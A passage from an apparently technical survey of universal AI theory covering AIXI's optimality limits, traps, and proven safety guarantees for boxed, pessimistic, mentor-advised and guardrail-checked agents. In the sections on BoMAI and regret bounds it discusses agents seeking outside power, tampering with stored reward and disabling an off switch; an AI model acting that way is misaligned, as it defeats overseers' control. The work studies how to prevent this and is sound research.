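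Σ 2^(−length of q) · (future reward of the policy if q is the environment).

AIXI's formula has no adjustable parameters apart from the choice of universal machine and how far ahead the agent looks. The agent's predictions also satisfy a version of Solomonoff's bound, and the probabilities it predicts converge to the true ones for the actions it takes.

The bound does not cover actions that AIXI doesn't take. A predictor sees the correct bit after every guess, so one error can rule out half of the remaining weight, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions. Hutter illustrates this with a class of environments in which one action out of N always earns a reward and the others never do. A combination lock with 2^20 settings is an example. Specifying the right setting takes about 20 bits, and a predictor shown the setting bit by bit would make at most about 20 errors. Someone trying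 combinations learns from each failure only that one setting is wrong, and may fail 1,048,575 times. In general, the number of errors can be around 2^K(μ) instead of K(μ). Hutter calls this bound vacuous because no agent's lifetime is long enough for it to matter.

He suggests a way to use such a bound. Once the agent's experience contains most of the information about its environment, for example because somebody has told it the combination, the bound depends on the complexity of the environment given that experience. This may be only a few bits, in which case 2 to that power would be small. The argument assumes that the environment supplies the information early, and it does not bound how much the agent loses before then.

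A simpler example shows that even the limit guarantee can fail. There are two possible environments and two actions. In one environment, choosing the first action on the first step gives a reward of 1 forever, and choosing the second gives 0 forever. In the other environment, the rewards are reversed. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in will choose wrongly in one of them, and nothing it does later can change its reward. An agent is *self-optimizing* if its average reward converges to that of the best policy for its actual environment. Hutter states that no universal agent, including AIXI, can be self-optimizing in general.

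Hutter proposed a more lenient standard, which compares the agent at each step with the best it could do from its current position, so that the fatal first step counts as one wrong decision. He expected AIXI to meet this standard in every relevant environment and to be "universally optimal", but noted that theorems of this kind are often too weak to be of practical use. He called non-asymptotic bounds on AIXI's reward the major theoretical challenge. Six years later, in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) still described the convergence results for AIXI as much weaker than those for prediction, and said that AIXI lacked a convincing notion of optimality.

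### Priors that ruin the agent

For prediction, changing the universal machine only adds a constant to the error bound. Leike and Hutter constructed universal priors under which AIXI behaves badly, showing that it has no such invariance. These priors give every computable environment positive weight, so they meet the formal definition of a universal prior.

Their *indifference prior* is for an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps and, in the simplest case, two actions, 0 and 1. The new machine reads the first m bits of its program as a key. It flips the agent's action on step i if the ith bit of the key is 1, then runs the rest of the program on an ordinary universal machine. The prior gives all 2^m keys equal weight, so whatever the agent does, the flipped sequence of actions is equally likely to be any of the 2^m possible sequences. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward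 and is optimal, so AIXI's behaviour depends only on how its designer breaks ties. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural, since its shortest program is more than m bits long. The machine also has to match the agent's lifetime, and the theorem fails if the agent lives longer than m steps.

The *dogmatic prior* does not have this weakness. Choose any computable policy π and a small number ε, say 0.01, with rewards scaled so that the value of a policy is between 0 and 1. Construct an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, and gives zero reward forever once it deviates. Then let the new prior be

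ξ′ = ν/2 + (ε/2)·ξ.

While the agent follows π, both parts predict the same observations, so no evidence can favour one over the other. The agent's belief in ν therefore stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 99 percent. If the agent deviated, it would get nothing under ν and at most the maximum reward of 1 under the other part, which holds the remaining 1 percent of belief. The value of deviating is thus at most about 0.0099, so the agent keeps following π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

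AIXI with a dogmatic prior can follow a poor policy π forever, because it falsely believes that deviating from π is fatal and never tests that belief. In Leike and Hutter's example, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π earns an average of 1/3 per bit, less than it would by tossing a coin. A similar prior can keep it pulling one lever of a slot machine for its whole life, provided the lever pays something.

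Leike and Hutter calculate that with ε = 0.01, running an ordinary program on the dogmatic machine takes only seven extra bits. Those bits add at most seven wrong guesses over all time for a predictor, but they can determine every action AIXI takes. The predictor is sure to receive the data that would correct a bad prior, while AIXI may never receive it.

There are exceptions for restricted versions of the problem. An agent that looks only one step ahead succeeds at sequence prediction under any universal prior, since a threat about the distant future cannot influence it. A Bayesian agent also learns to act optimally if its prior covers only environments with finitely many states that it can always revisit, and if it looks further ahead as time passes.

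The theorems show that the definition of a universal prior allows bad priors, not that a typical one is bad. Even if nobody would choose a dogmatic prior, a guarantee for AIXI would have to specify which universal machine it uses. Nobody has a convincing criterion for a natural machine. One could require that the machine and some reference machine can each simulate the other with a short translator, but one would still have to choose the reference machine. Markus Müller tried to avoid an arbitrary choice by looking for a stable distribution over universal machines, based on how easily they simulate one another, and found that none exists.

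The same freedom undermines Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which is a policy's average reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI scores highest by construction if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. Under other priors, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to zero, and a policy that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

AIXI is also provably Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This guarantee does not depend on the prior, but Leike and Hutter showed that it is trivial because every policy is Pareto optimal. To dominate a policy π, another policy would have to do better in some environment, so the two must at some point choose different actions after the same history. There is a computable environment that reproduces this history, then gives a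 reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse there, so it does not dominate π.

### Optimal in the limit

After these results, Leike (2016) concluded in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that only one family of standards for general environments was both achievable and independent of the prior. This is *asymptotic optimality*, a precise form of the lenient comparison that Hutter had proposed. An agent's shortfall at each step is the expected future reward of the best policy minus that of the agent's own policy, with distant rewards counting less. Asymptotic optimality requires this shortfall to tend to zero, in one of several senses.

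| Kind | What must tend to zero | Agents that achieve it in all computable environments |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The shortfall itself, with probability one | No deterministic agent |
| In mean | The expected shortfall | Thompson sampling |
| Weak | The average shortfall over all steps so far, with probability one | BayesExp, under a condition on how far ahead it looks |

Strong asymptotic optimality implies both the weak and in-mean versions, neither of which implies the other. These two versions allow infinitely many serious mistakes, but the in-mean version requires the mistakes to become ever less probable, and the weak version requires them to take up a vanishing fraction of the time.

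AIXI achieves none of them. Laurent Orseau proved this in 2010 with an environment in which one action always gives a reward of 1/2 and the alternative is a long detour with no reward. AIXI eventually stops trying the detour. A second environment is identical until then, but afterwards the detour leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI never takes the detour again, so its shortfall stays at 1/2. The argument covers every Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward under a prior containing all computable environments, not only those with a strange prior.

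An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep exploring, each time for long enough to see whether departing from its current policy yields more reward. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp is a Bayesian agent that adds exploration phases whenever it expects to learn enough from them. Thompson sampling draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. It explores as a side effect of this randomness.

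Leike gives an informal reason why this works. If the agent draws an environment in which it expects more reward than the true one gives, the low rewards it receives are evidence against that environment. If it expects too little, it may not notice. But the true environment always keeps some weight, so the agent occasionally draws it, or another whose best policy is equally good, and finds that it can do better than it expected under the pessimistic environments. In the long run its beliefs concentrate on environments whose best policies are also good in the true one. His actual proof is different, because in random environments low rewards may be bad luck rather than a sign that the agent expected too much.

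He also showed that this version of Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because it keeps making exploratory detours and doesn't abandon them in time. No one knew whether any agent could be strongly asymptotically optimal until 2019, when Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter described a randomised agent that achieves this in all computable environments, provided it looks only a bounded number of steps ahead.

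None of these theorems bounds how long the agent takes to become nearly optimal. A common finite standard would require the agent to be within ε of optimal, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of steps that is polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ. Leike writes that this is impossible in general environments. His example of how much reward Thompson sampling can lose is a slot machine with n + 1 levers. One lever is known to pay slightly less than 1, one of the other n pays exactly 1, and the rest pay nothing. If n is a million and the known lever pays 0.999, Thompson sampling tries about 500,000 levers on average before it finds the best one, and loses nearly the full reward on each try. Afterwards it gains 0.001 per pull over an agent that always pulls the known lever, so it takes at least 500 million pulls to break even. An agent that expects fewer pulls than that does better by staying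 with the known lever, although this makes it asymptotically suboptimal.

As Leike points out, all these standards ignore any finite number of steps, so an agent may perform arbitrarily badly at first. An agent in a trap also meets them, because every action there is equally bad and therefore optimal, and the exploration they require can lead an agent into a trap. Leike proves that if the environment always allows recovery from mistakes and the discounting is suitable, in-mean asymptotic optimality implies that the agent's regret, its total loss compared with the best policy, grows more slowly than time. This result is more useful because it concerns the reward the agent actually collects, though it is still a guarantee only in the limit.

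### The cost of computation

The discussion so far has ignored the computation needed to choose actions. Hutter described AIXI as computable only asymptotically, meaning that a calculation would settle on the right action after an unknown time. Leike proved that in his formulation AIXI is not computable even in this sense, although a calculation can settle on actions whose value is within any chosen ε of the best.

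Hutter's computable substitute, AIXItl, is measured only against programs that have at most l bits and take at most t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its expected reward. AIXItl accepts a program only if there is a formal proof, of limited length, that its estimates never exceed its true expected reward under ξ. It finds these proofs by checking every string of that length. Then, in each cycle, it runs all the accepted programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

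AIXItl takes on the order of t·2^l steps per cycle. If l is 100 bits, about 12 characters of text, and t is a billion steps per program, that is about 10^39 steps. A computer performing 10^18 steps a second would need 40 trillion years to choose one action. Before the first action, AIXItl must also search for proofs, which takes on the order of P²·2^P steps for proofs of P bits. With P = 1,000, that is about 10^307 steps, as many as AIXItl would need to choose some 10^268 actions. Hutter acknowledges that this limits the practical significance of the time bound. The guarantee also covers only programs with a short proof of the claims they make about their actions, so it excludes programs that act well but lack such a proof.

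Leike's *Gödel prior* uses this last condition to disable AIXItl. It relies on a program that lists all the consequences of Peano arithmetic and halts if it finds a contradiction. Assuming that arithmetic is consistent, this program never halts. Leike alters the universal machine so that in cycle k it first runs the program for k steps and, if the program has halted, outputs an impossibly high claim of reward. This never happens, so the altered machine behaves like the original and gives the same prior. But a proof in Peano arithmetic that some program's claims are always sound would also prove that the search for a contradiction never halts, and hence that arithmetic is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof. AIXItl therefore accepts no programs, whatever limits its designer sets on time, program length and proof length, even though only the description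 of the machine has changed.

A related construction has an even more impressive asymptotic guarantee. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002), Hutter describes one algorithm that solves any precisely specified problem nearly as fast as the best program for it. It divides its time between three tasks:

- It spends 10 percent searching for proofs that some program solves the problem within some time bound.
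- It spends 10 percent calculating those time bounds for the input at hand.
- It spends 80 percent running the program with the best bound found so far, starting again at intervals with twice the time, so that it can switch to a better program.

Starting again costs at most a factor of four, and using 80 percent of the time raises this to five. For any program p with a provable time bound t(x) on input x, the total time is at most

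5·t(x) + d·(time to calculate t(x)) + c.

The constants c and d do not depend on the input. For matrix multiplication, this algorithm's running time would grow as slowly as that of the best provably correct method, even one that nobody has discovered. But c includes the time to find the proof and grows as 2 to the power of the proof's length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, c is more than 10^301 steps. The constant d also grows exponentially, as 2 to the power of the combined length of the program and its time bound. Big-O notation omits c, so the factor of five looks like the only slowdown, which makes this perhaps the purest example of a galactic algorithm.

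### Agents inside their environment

AIXI is defined as an agent outside the world it acts on. It has beliefs about programs that receive its actions and return observations, and nothing that happens in the world can change how it computes. A real machine, however, runs on hardware that its own actions can damage. Hutter noted this problem in 2003 with the example of a robot that works perfectly until its battery runs flat, so it has no time to learn from experience that it needs recharging.

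Solomonoff's bound requires the true source to have positive weight in the prior. AIXI is not computable, so an environment that contains another AIXI is not among the computable environments in its prior, and the bound doesn't apply. Leike's thesis solves this with a larger class of environments that includes those containing such agents. He proves that agents using Thompson sampling over this class converge in the limit to approximate Nash equilibria, in which no agent could gain much by changing only its own policy.

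Two 2025 papers studied embedded versions of AIXI that predict their own actions along with their observations. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Hutter proved that several commonly alleged failures do occur in one such variant. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues showed that such agents can use their self-prediction to reason about others that run similar algorithms, and can reach forms of cooperation that standard agents cannot.

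If an agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, its whole history can be treated as a single sequence. If the process that generates this sequence, agent and world together, has weight w in the prior, the argument behind Solomonoff's bound applies with ln(1/w) in place of K(μ)·ln 2. This gives a finite bound on how badly the agent predicts what it will do and see, but no bound on lost reward, because the sequence contains only the actions that the agent took.

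## Value learners that are safe only in the limit

In 2019 Michael Cohen and two co-authors proved that, under certain assumptions, an idealised agent would eventually have no reason to seek power in the outside world. In the forum post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Cohen wrote that an agent that is safe for its entire lifetime would be better. But he argued that nobody can prove lifetime safety with certainty, even for an agent that learns human values in exactly the right way.

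### The cosmic-ray argument

The argument has four steps.

1. Suppose somebody has designed an agent that knows what counts as evidence about the values people would endorse on reflection.
2. Such an agent can come to believe almost any account of human values, depending on what it observes. Some finite sequence of observations would therefore convince it that everyone is better off dead.
3. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in computer memory. There is a probability above zero that they flip exactly the bits needed to write that sequence into the agent's memory.
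4. The agent is therefore not safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1.

The fraction of bits flipped by cosmic rays eventually settles at a very small value, which a competent value learner should be able to handle. Cohen presumes that the agent is still safe in the limit. He accepts the risk of cosmic rays and uses the example to ask which theorems designers should aim for.

The argument rules out only a guarantee of safety with probability exactly 1. If the false sequence required 1,000 particular bits to flip, each independently with a chance of one in a million, its probability would be 10^(−6000). A theorem could still guarantee safety at every step with probability 1 − δ for some tiny δ. One commenter objected to the title for a similar reason, saying the post shows only that nobody has yet proved anything stronger for value learning.

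This commenter expected a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound to be possible, under which the agent is probably close to optimal by some time T. Like Leike, the commenter doubted that such a bound could hold in general environments, but thought it probably would in Markov decision processes, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. Another reply pointed to delegative reinforcement learning, in which an agent leaves risky choices to an advisor and has a finite regret bound under similar restrictions.

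A PAC bound doesn't cover what happens before time T, and that is when an inexperienced agent is most likely to do permanent damage.

### Traps

A trap is an action or state after which the agent can never recover the value it has lost. For example:

- Day 1: an agent that runs a power station destroys it.
- Day 2 onwards: no action can bring the power station back, so no action is a mistake.

This agent makes one mistake in total, so it satisfies any guarantee of finitely many mistakes, and even a mistake bound of one.

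Much of reinforcement learning theory excludes traps by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning here that the agent can get from any state to any other. A participant in the discussion under Cohen's post proposed a milder assumption, that some baseline policy, such as a human advisor's, always leaves the agent able to return to the best course in a limited time. When someone objected that this is usually impossible in the real world, the participant replied that most reasonable-looking actions have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption holds approximately. How good the approximation must be depends on how often the agent acts. If only one decision in a million were irreversible, an agent that makes 315 million decisions over ten years would still make 315 irreversible ones.

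### Why curiosity is fatal

An asymptotically optimal agent eventually acts as well as possible from wherever it finds itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that in a dangerous environment this property leads to disaster. They make two assumptions:

- The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, so its shortfall from the best policy tends to zero with probability 1.
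- In the true environment, the agent's expected future reward does not come arbitrarily close to the maximum. They call this the No Heaven assumption.

The theorem is that any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or permanently loses the ability to do so. The researchers call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that cannot find a way to destroy itself has lost much of its normal ability to act.

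The proof first shows that the agent must try everything infinitely often, using the kind of argument Orseau made against AIXI. Suppose the agent can press a red button on any day but stops after five presses. In a second environment, identical until the sixth press, that press leads to maximal reward forever. The agent never presses the button a sixth time, so its shortfall in the second environment doesn't tend to zero. This contradicts the first assumption, so the agent must keep pressing the button. If each press has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 presses is about one in 23,000.

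One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, so he could not be asymptotically optimal.

The theorem is itself asymptotic, so it gives no date by which the agent will be destroyed or incapacitated. But it shows that asymptotic optimality is a bad goal for an agent in a world with traps. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal because it may stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable given the risk.

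An alternative agent, called Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor and consults the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and stops asking for help. Neither result rules out a fatal mistake while Mentee's model of the world is still poor.

### An agent in a sealed room

BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, is the agent that prompted Cohen's post. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) places it on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI works in episodes and tries to maximise only the current episode's reward. Opening the door ends the episode, so any effect on the outside world comes too late to change that reward. An agent that understands this has nothing to gain from power outside the room.

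But BoMAI has to learn this, and its experience fits more than one explanation. Its reward might be the number the operator enters or the number stored in the computer's memory, which someone could alter after the door opens. Both explanations make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. The researchers therefore use a prior that favours the harmless explanation. Each world-model's weight includes a factor β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the amount of memory the model needs during an episode. The researchers assume that any sufficiently accurate model in which the agent could gain from influencing the outside world needs more memory than the true one.

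BoMAI's safety theorem shows that as β tends to zero, the probability that its world-model is harmless from some episode onwards tends to 1. The theorem doesn't specify which episode. For a given β, the proof bounds the probability of failure by the total prior weight of the models that need more memory than the true one, divided by the prior weight of the true one. Nobody can calculate this ratio without knowing the true model. The guarantee that BoMAI will earn at least as much reward as a human mentor also holds only in the limit.

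A later paper on the same agent, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), makes only informal claims about the period before the limit. One is that an agent doesn't become safe by accident, so whatever eventually makes it safe should operate throughout its lifetime. That may be true, but the theorem would still hold if BoMAI were dangerous for its first billion episodes.

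### Pessimists with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent whose safety guarantee applies from the first step. The agent takes its most probable world-models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95 percent. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. This makes it reluctant to try anything new, so it sometimes lets a mentor choose, and always does if every policy's worst-case expected reward is zero.

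Let E be an event that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe. The theorem says that, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c·w(μ)),

the agent never causes E for the first time, at any step. Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment μ. The constant c is the weight of another environment, μ_E, divided by w(μ). The environment μ_E is identical to μ until E happens, and gives zero reward forever afterwards. The agent's class of world-models must include both environments, which it does if a program of limited complexity can recognise E. The designers don't have to know how to describe E themselves.

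Until E happens, μ and μ_E make identical predictions, so no evidence can change the ratio of their weights. The weight of the true environment can fall through bad luck, but Doob's inequality, a standard result about fair bets, limits the probability of a large fall. For example, the probability that the weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 percent. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E therefore stays among the models that the agent considers. The worst-case value of causing E is then zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor.

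The product c·w(μ) is the prior weight of μ_E. Limiting the probability of failure to 1 percent requires 1 − β to be at most a hundredth of that weight. Under a universal prior, if the shortest program for μ_E is 1,000 bits long, 1 − β can be at most about 10^(−303). The agent would then have to consider almost every model that the evidence had not ruled out, and would probably leave nearly everything to the mentor for a very long time.

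Cohen and Hutter reply that w(μ) is less of a problem than it seems, because the mentor could choose the first N actions and the agent's beliefs at that point could serve as a new prior that gives the true environment much more weight. This helps with w(μ) but not with c, because the mentor's actions provide no evidence for μ over μ_E. If describing E takes 100 extra bits, c is about 10^(−30). Even an agent that had ruled out every other model would then need 1 − β to be below about 10^(−32). Nobody can calculate c for the catastrophes the theorem is meant for, because nobody knows how to describe them.

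Only the pessimistic agent's safety result holds at every step. In the limit, the agent earns at least as much reward as its mentor and the probability that it asks for help tends to zero, but neither result includes a rate of convergence. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds, but note that traps make regret bounds impossible in general environments.

### A guardrail that listens to cautious theories

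*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar mathematics to a guardrail, a check that blocks actions that are too likely to cause harm. It compares the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote fails if that member is outvoted. It is safer to follow the member who predicts the most harm, while giving less weight to implausible theories.

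Their first result assumes that observations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. At each step, the guardrail finds the theory with the largest product of current probability and predicted harm, and uses that theory's prediction as its estimate. After some time N, the estimate is never below the true probability of harm. The theorem gives no value for N, which depends on how quickly the evidence lowers the odds of rival theories relative to the true one. Suppose a rival starts with 2^1000 times the weight of the true theory, and each observation lowers the natural logarithm of its odds by 0.01 on average. The two theories have equal weight after about 69,000 observations. This takes longer if the rival's predictions are closer to those of the true theory, and there may be rivals whose predictions are arbitrarily close.

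The second result drops the assumption of independence, which fails whenever an agent's actions affect what it sees. Let δ be an acceptable failure probability, and let α be a threshold smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory. The method goes through the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the running total, including its own. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest prediction among the kept theories, at every step and for every action the agent might consider.

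Setting α requires a lower bound on the prior weight of the true theory, which nobody has for the real world. The bound was known in the experiment, which used a ten-lever slot machine that explodes if the reward is too high. There were 1,024 equally likely theories of how the levers pay, so the true one had a prior weight of 1/1024, and limiting the failure probability to 1 percent requires α to be below about 0.00001. When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was close to one, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At middling values it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

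A limit on the risk of each action must also account for the number of actions. In the experiment, even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted actions with up to a 10 percent risk. If each action carries a 10 percent risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 actions is 93 percent. To keep the total risk below 1 percent over 315 million decisions, the limit for each decision would have to be about 3·10^(−11).

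Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among the open problems. A simple theory might fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They have no bound on how much useful activity this would prevent.

### Scientist AI

Bengio now leads research on a design called Scientist AI at the nonprofit LawZero. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the aim as separating an understanding of the world from any preference about how it unfolds. LawZero announced a formal safety case for the design in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) and called its framework a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI.

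*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for one component, the Predictor, which estimates how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed set of data. Its training never rewards it for what happens when people use its answers. Training could still happen to produce a Predictor whose errors lead to harm, and the main theorem bounds the probability of this. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even with a guardrail, would raise the odds of harm by more than a chosen threshold.

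This is a finite guarantee, unlike the researchers' baseline result on safety in the limit. But the bound contains a term, R_shell, that nobody has measured. It describes how common dangerous Predictors are among those with a similar training loss, before training favours any of them. The researchers argue that R_shell should be tiny because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio made the related claim that predictors with their own goals occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

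The probability of harm depends on whether the errors are independent. If harm requires 100 underestimates, each with an independent chance of one in ten, the probability is 10^(−100). If a single fault can cause all 100, it could be as high as one in ten. The theorem also needs assumptions about training, because a procedure that happened to favour dangerous Predictors could make them common even if they were rare at the start. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely when training does not reward consequences, since only accidental correlations could then favour dangerous Predictors.

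The 2024 bounds limited the true probability of harm, whereas the 2026 theorem measures harm by the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign given the same prior and data. This avoids the need to know the prior weight of the true theory but weakens the guarantee. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, the ideal reasoner may miss it, and a Predictor that copies the ideal reasoner perfectly would still count as safe.

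## Regret bounds in the learning-theoretic agenda

Delegative reinforcement learning, which came up in the replies to Cohen's post on value learning, is part of the learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme that Vanessa Kosoy set out in 2018. Researchers first state what a safe agent must achieve as a bound on its regret, then look for algorithms that provably meet that bound. If the agent's score covers everything its users care about, researchers don't need a separate theory for each kind of failure. For example, an agent that disabled its off switch would score badly, which a low enough regret bound rules out.

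### Regret, Bayesian regret and learnability

Let μ be an environment that pays a reward between 0 and 1 on each of T steps. Write V*(μ, T) for the largest total reward that any policy can expect in μ, and V(π, μ, T) for the total that the policy π can expect. The regret of π is the difference:

R(π, μ, T) = V*(μ, T) − V(π, μ, T).

Regret can never exceed T, so a bound of T or more is vacuous. Dividing by T gives the average regret per step.

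*Bayesian regret* averages over environments. If the prior gives environment μ the weight w(μ), it is

Σ w(μ) · R(π, μ, T).

A policy with low Bayesian regret may still do badly in an environment with low prior probability. With N equally likely environments, the regret in any one of them is at most N times the Bayesian regret, because the Bayesian regret is the average of the N regrets and none of them is negative.

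A class of environments is *learnable* if we can choose one policy for each T, shared by every environment in the class, so that the average regret in each environment tends to zero as T grows. Learnability is a guarantee about the limit, and a regret bound adds how fast the average regret approaches it.

### Choosing among N predictors

In the standard example, N predictors each make a forecast every day, and each forecast has a loss between 0 and 1. Each day a learner picks one predictor to follow and afterwards sees all of their losses. None of the predictors has to be perfect. Regret here is the learner's expected total loss minus the lowest total loss of any single predictor.

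The learner gives each predictor the weight exp(−η·L), where L is the predictor's total loss so far and η is a small positive number, and picks a predictor at random in proportion to the weights. The weights add up to N at the start. After T days they still add up to at least the weight of the best predictor, exp(−η·L_best). On each day, the logarithm of the sum changes by at most −η times the learner's expected loss, plus η²/8, by a lemma that Hoeffding used to prove his inequality. Adding up the days and rearranging gives

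regret ≤ ln N/η + ηT/8.

The choice η = √(8·ln N/T) makes the two terms equal, and the bound becomes

regret ≤ √(T·ln N/2).

This bound is finite and explicit, and it holds uniformly for any N predictors and any sequence of losses. The bound on average regret falls to 0.05 after 200·ln N days, so doubling the number of predictors adds only about 139 days. The learner needs about 13,900 days for N = 2^100, and about 139 million days for all programs of a million bits. At one forecast a second instead of one a day, 139 million forecasts take less than four and a half years.

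The learner has to update every weight on every round. With 2^100 predictors and 10^18 updates a second, a single round takes about 40,000 years. The computation grows with the number of programs, rather than with the length of a program as the data requirement does. The learner can avoid going through the predictors one by one only if the class has some structure that makes this possible.

The modest data requirement also depends on seeing how every predictor did. Someone playing a slot machine with K levers sees only the result of the lever they pull. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) cites a lower bound for this problem. If rewards are between −1 and 1, every learner has a regret of at least √(KT)/10 on some machine after T pulls. If K is 2^100, the average regret per pull on that machine stays above 0.05 until about 5·10^30 pulls.

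### Asking an adviser about traps

Neither example contains a trap, since a bad choice on one round doesn't affect the next. A class of environments with traps may not be learnable at all, as Hutter's example of two environments with opposite fatal actions showed. Researchers who don't assume traps away usually divide time into episodes and compare the agent with the best it could do from its position at the start of each episode, a standard much like Hutter's lenient one. Kosoy (2019) observes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms designed for sufficiently general classes under this standard eventually enter every trap they encounter.

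Her alternative keeps the strict definition of regret and adds an adviser. On each step, the agent either acts itself or lets the adviser act and sees what it did. The adviser must be *sane* in every state, meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-run value, and it takes an action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than ε. A sane adviser can still be quite bad. In a world without traps, even one that acts at random is sane for a small enough ε, so an agent that always let the adviser act could have high regret forever.

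The agent starts with N hypotheses. Each describes both how the world responds to actions and how the adviser behaves. The agent then repeats the following procedure:

1. It uses Thompson sampling to choose a hypothesis, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for m steps.
2. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the adviser some chance of taking that action in the current state. If any hypothesis does not, the agent lets the adviser act.
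3. It updates its beliefs after each step and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the true hypothesis is still on the list when the agent acts for itself, the action is safe, because the real adviser might have taken it too, and a sane adviser never takes an action that leads into a trap. The action may be unsafe if the agent has discarded the true hypothesis. Each discarded hypothesis had a probability below η of being true, and the agent can discard at most N, so under its prior the probability that it has discarded the true one is below ηN.

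The theorem measures regret with discounting. A reward n steps away counts γ^n as much as an immediate one, so the agent in effect looks about 1/(1−γ) steps ahead. Regret is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The Bayesian regret is at most

C·( ηN + t/m + √((1−γ)·m·ln N/η) + ((1−γ)·m·ln N/η²)·(1/ε + A) ),

where A is the number of actions and t measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be. A smaller η protects the true hypothesis but increases the last two terms. Balancing the terms and converting to a bound for each hypothesis separately gives, for γ close enough to 1,

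regret < C·( N^6·ln N·(1/ε + A)·(t + 1) )^(1/4) · (1−γ)^(1/4).

For a horizon T = 1/(1−γ), the total regret grows as T^(3/4), compared with √T for the predictors. The theorem proves only that some constant C exists.

If C is 1 and there are ten hypotheses, ten actions, an adviser who is right at least a tenth of the time, and t = 9, the bound falls to 0.05 at a horizon of about 7·10^13 steps, or 2.3 million years at one step a second. Because the rate is a fourth root, the horizon grows with the fourth power of C, so C = 10 would make it 10,000 times longer. With C = 1 but 2^100 hypotheses, the horizon is about 10^190 steps.

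Much of this comes from requiring a bound for every hypothesis, which multiplies the regret by N and therefore the horizon by N^4. A designer who accepted a bound on Bayesian regret instead could replace N^6 with N^2, and the horizon for ten hypotheses would fall to about 7·10^9 steps, or 230 years. Kosoy expects that other bounds are possible, for example in terms of the number of states and actions instead of N, but leaves them to future work. The algorithm also goes through the whole list of hypotheses whenever it checks an action, so it has the same computational problem as the N predictors.

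Traps also change what an average regret of 0.05 can mean. In the predictor example, it means many small losses. With traps, it is compatible with a 5 percent chance that the agent loses everything on the first step and behaves perfectly otherwise. Lowering that chance to 1 percent using this bound requires a horizon 625 times as long.

With high probability, the number of times the agent asks for help grows no faster than the fourth root of the horizon, multiplied by a factor that depends on N, A and ε. This bound is the main advance on the guarantees for Mentee and the pessimistic agent, whose requests for help die out at no stated rate. It requires a stronger assumption about the class, which has to be a finite list that contains the truth, including the truth about the adviser.

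Kosoy's stated method is to start with as many simplifying assumptions as necessary, as long as some of the core difficulty remains, and to remove them later. An earlier version required the adviser's most likely action to be the best one. A 2021 proposal drops the requirement that the adviser never enter a trap, and instead requires the agent to be no more likely to fail than the adviser alone. It still assumes that the adviser is well calibrated about the chance of failing soon.

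### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

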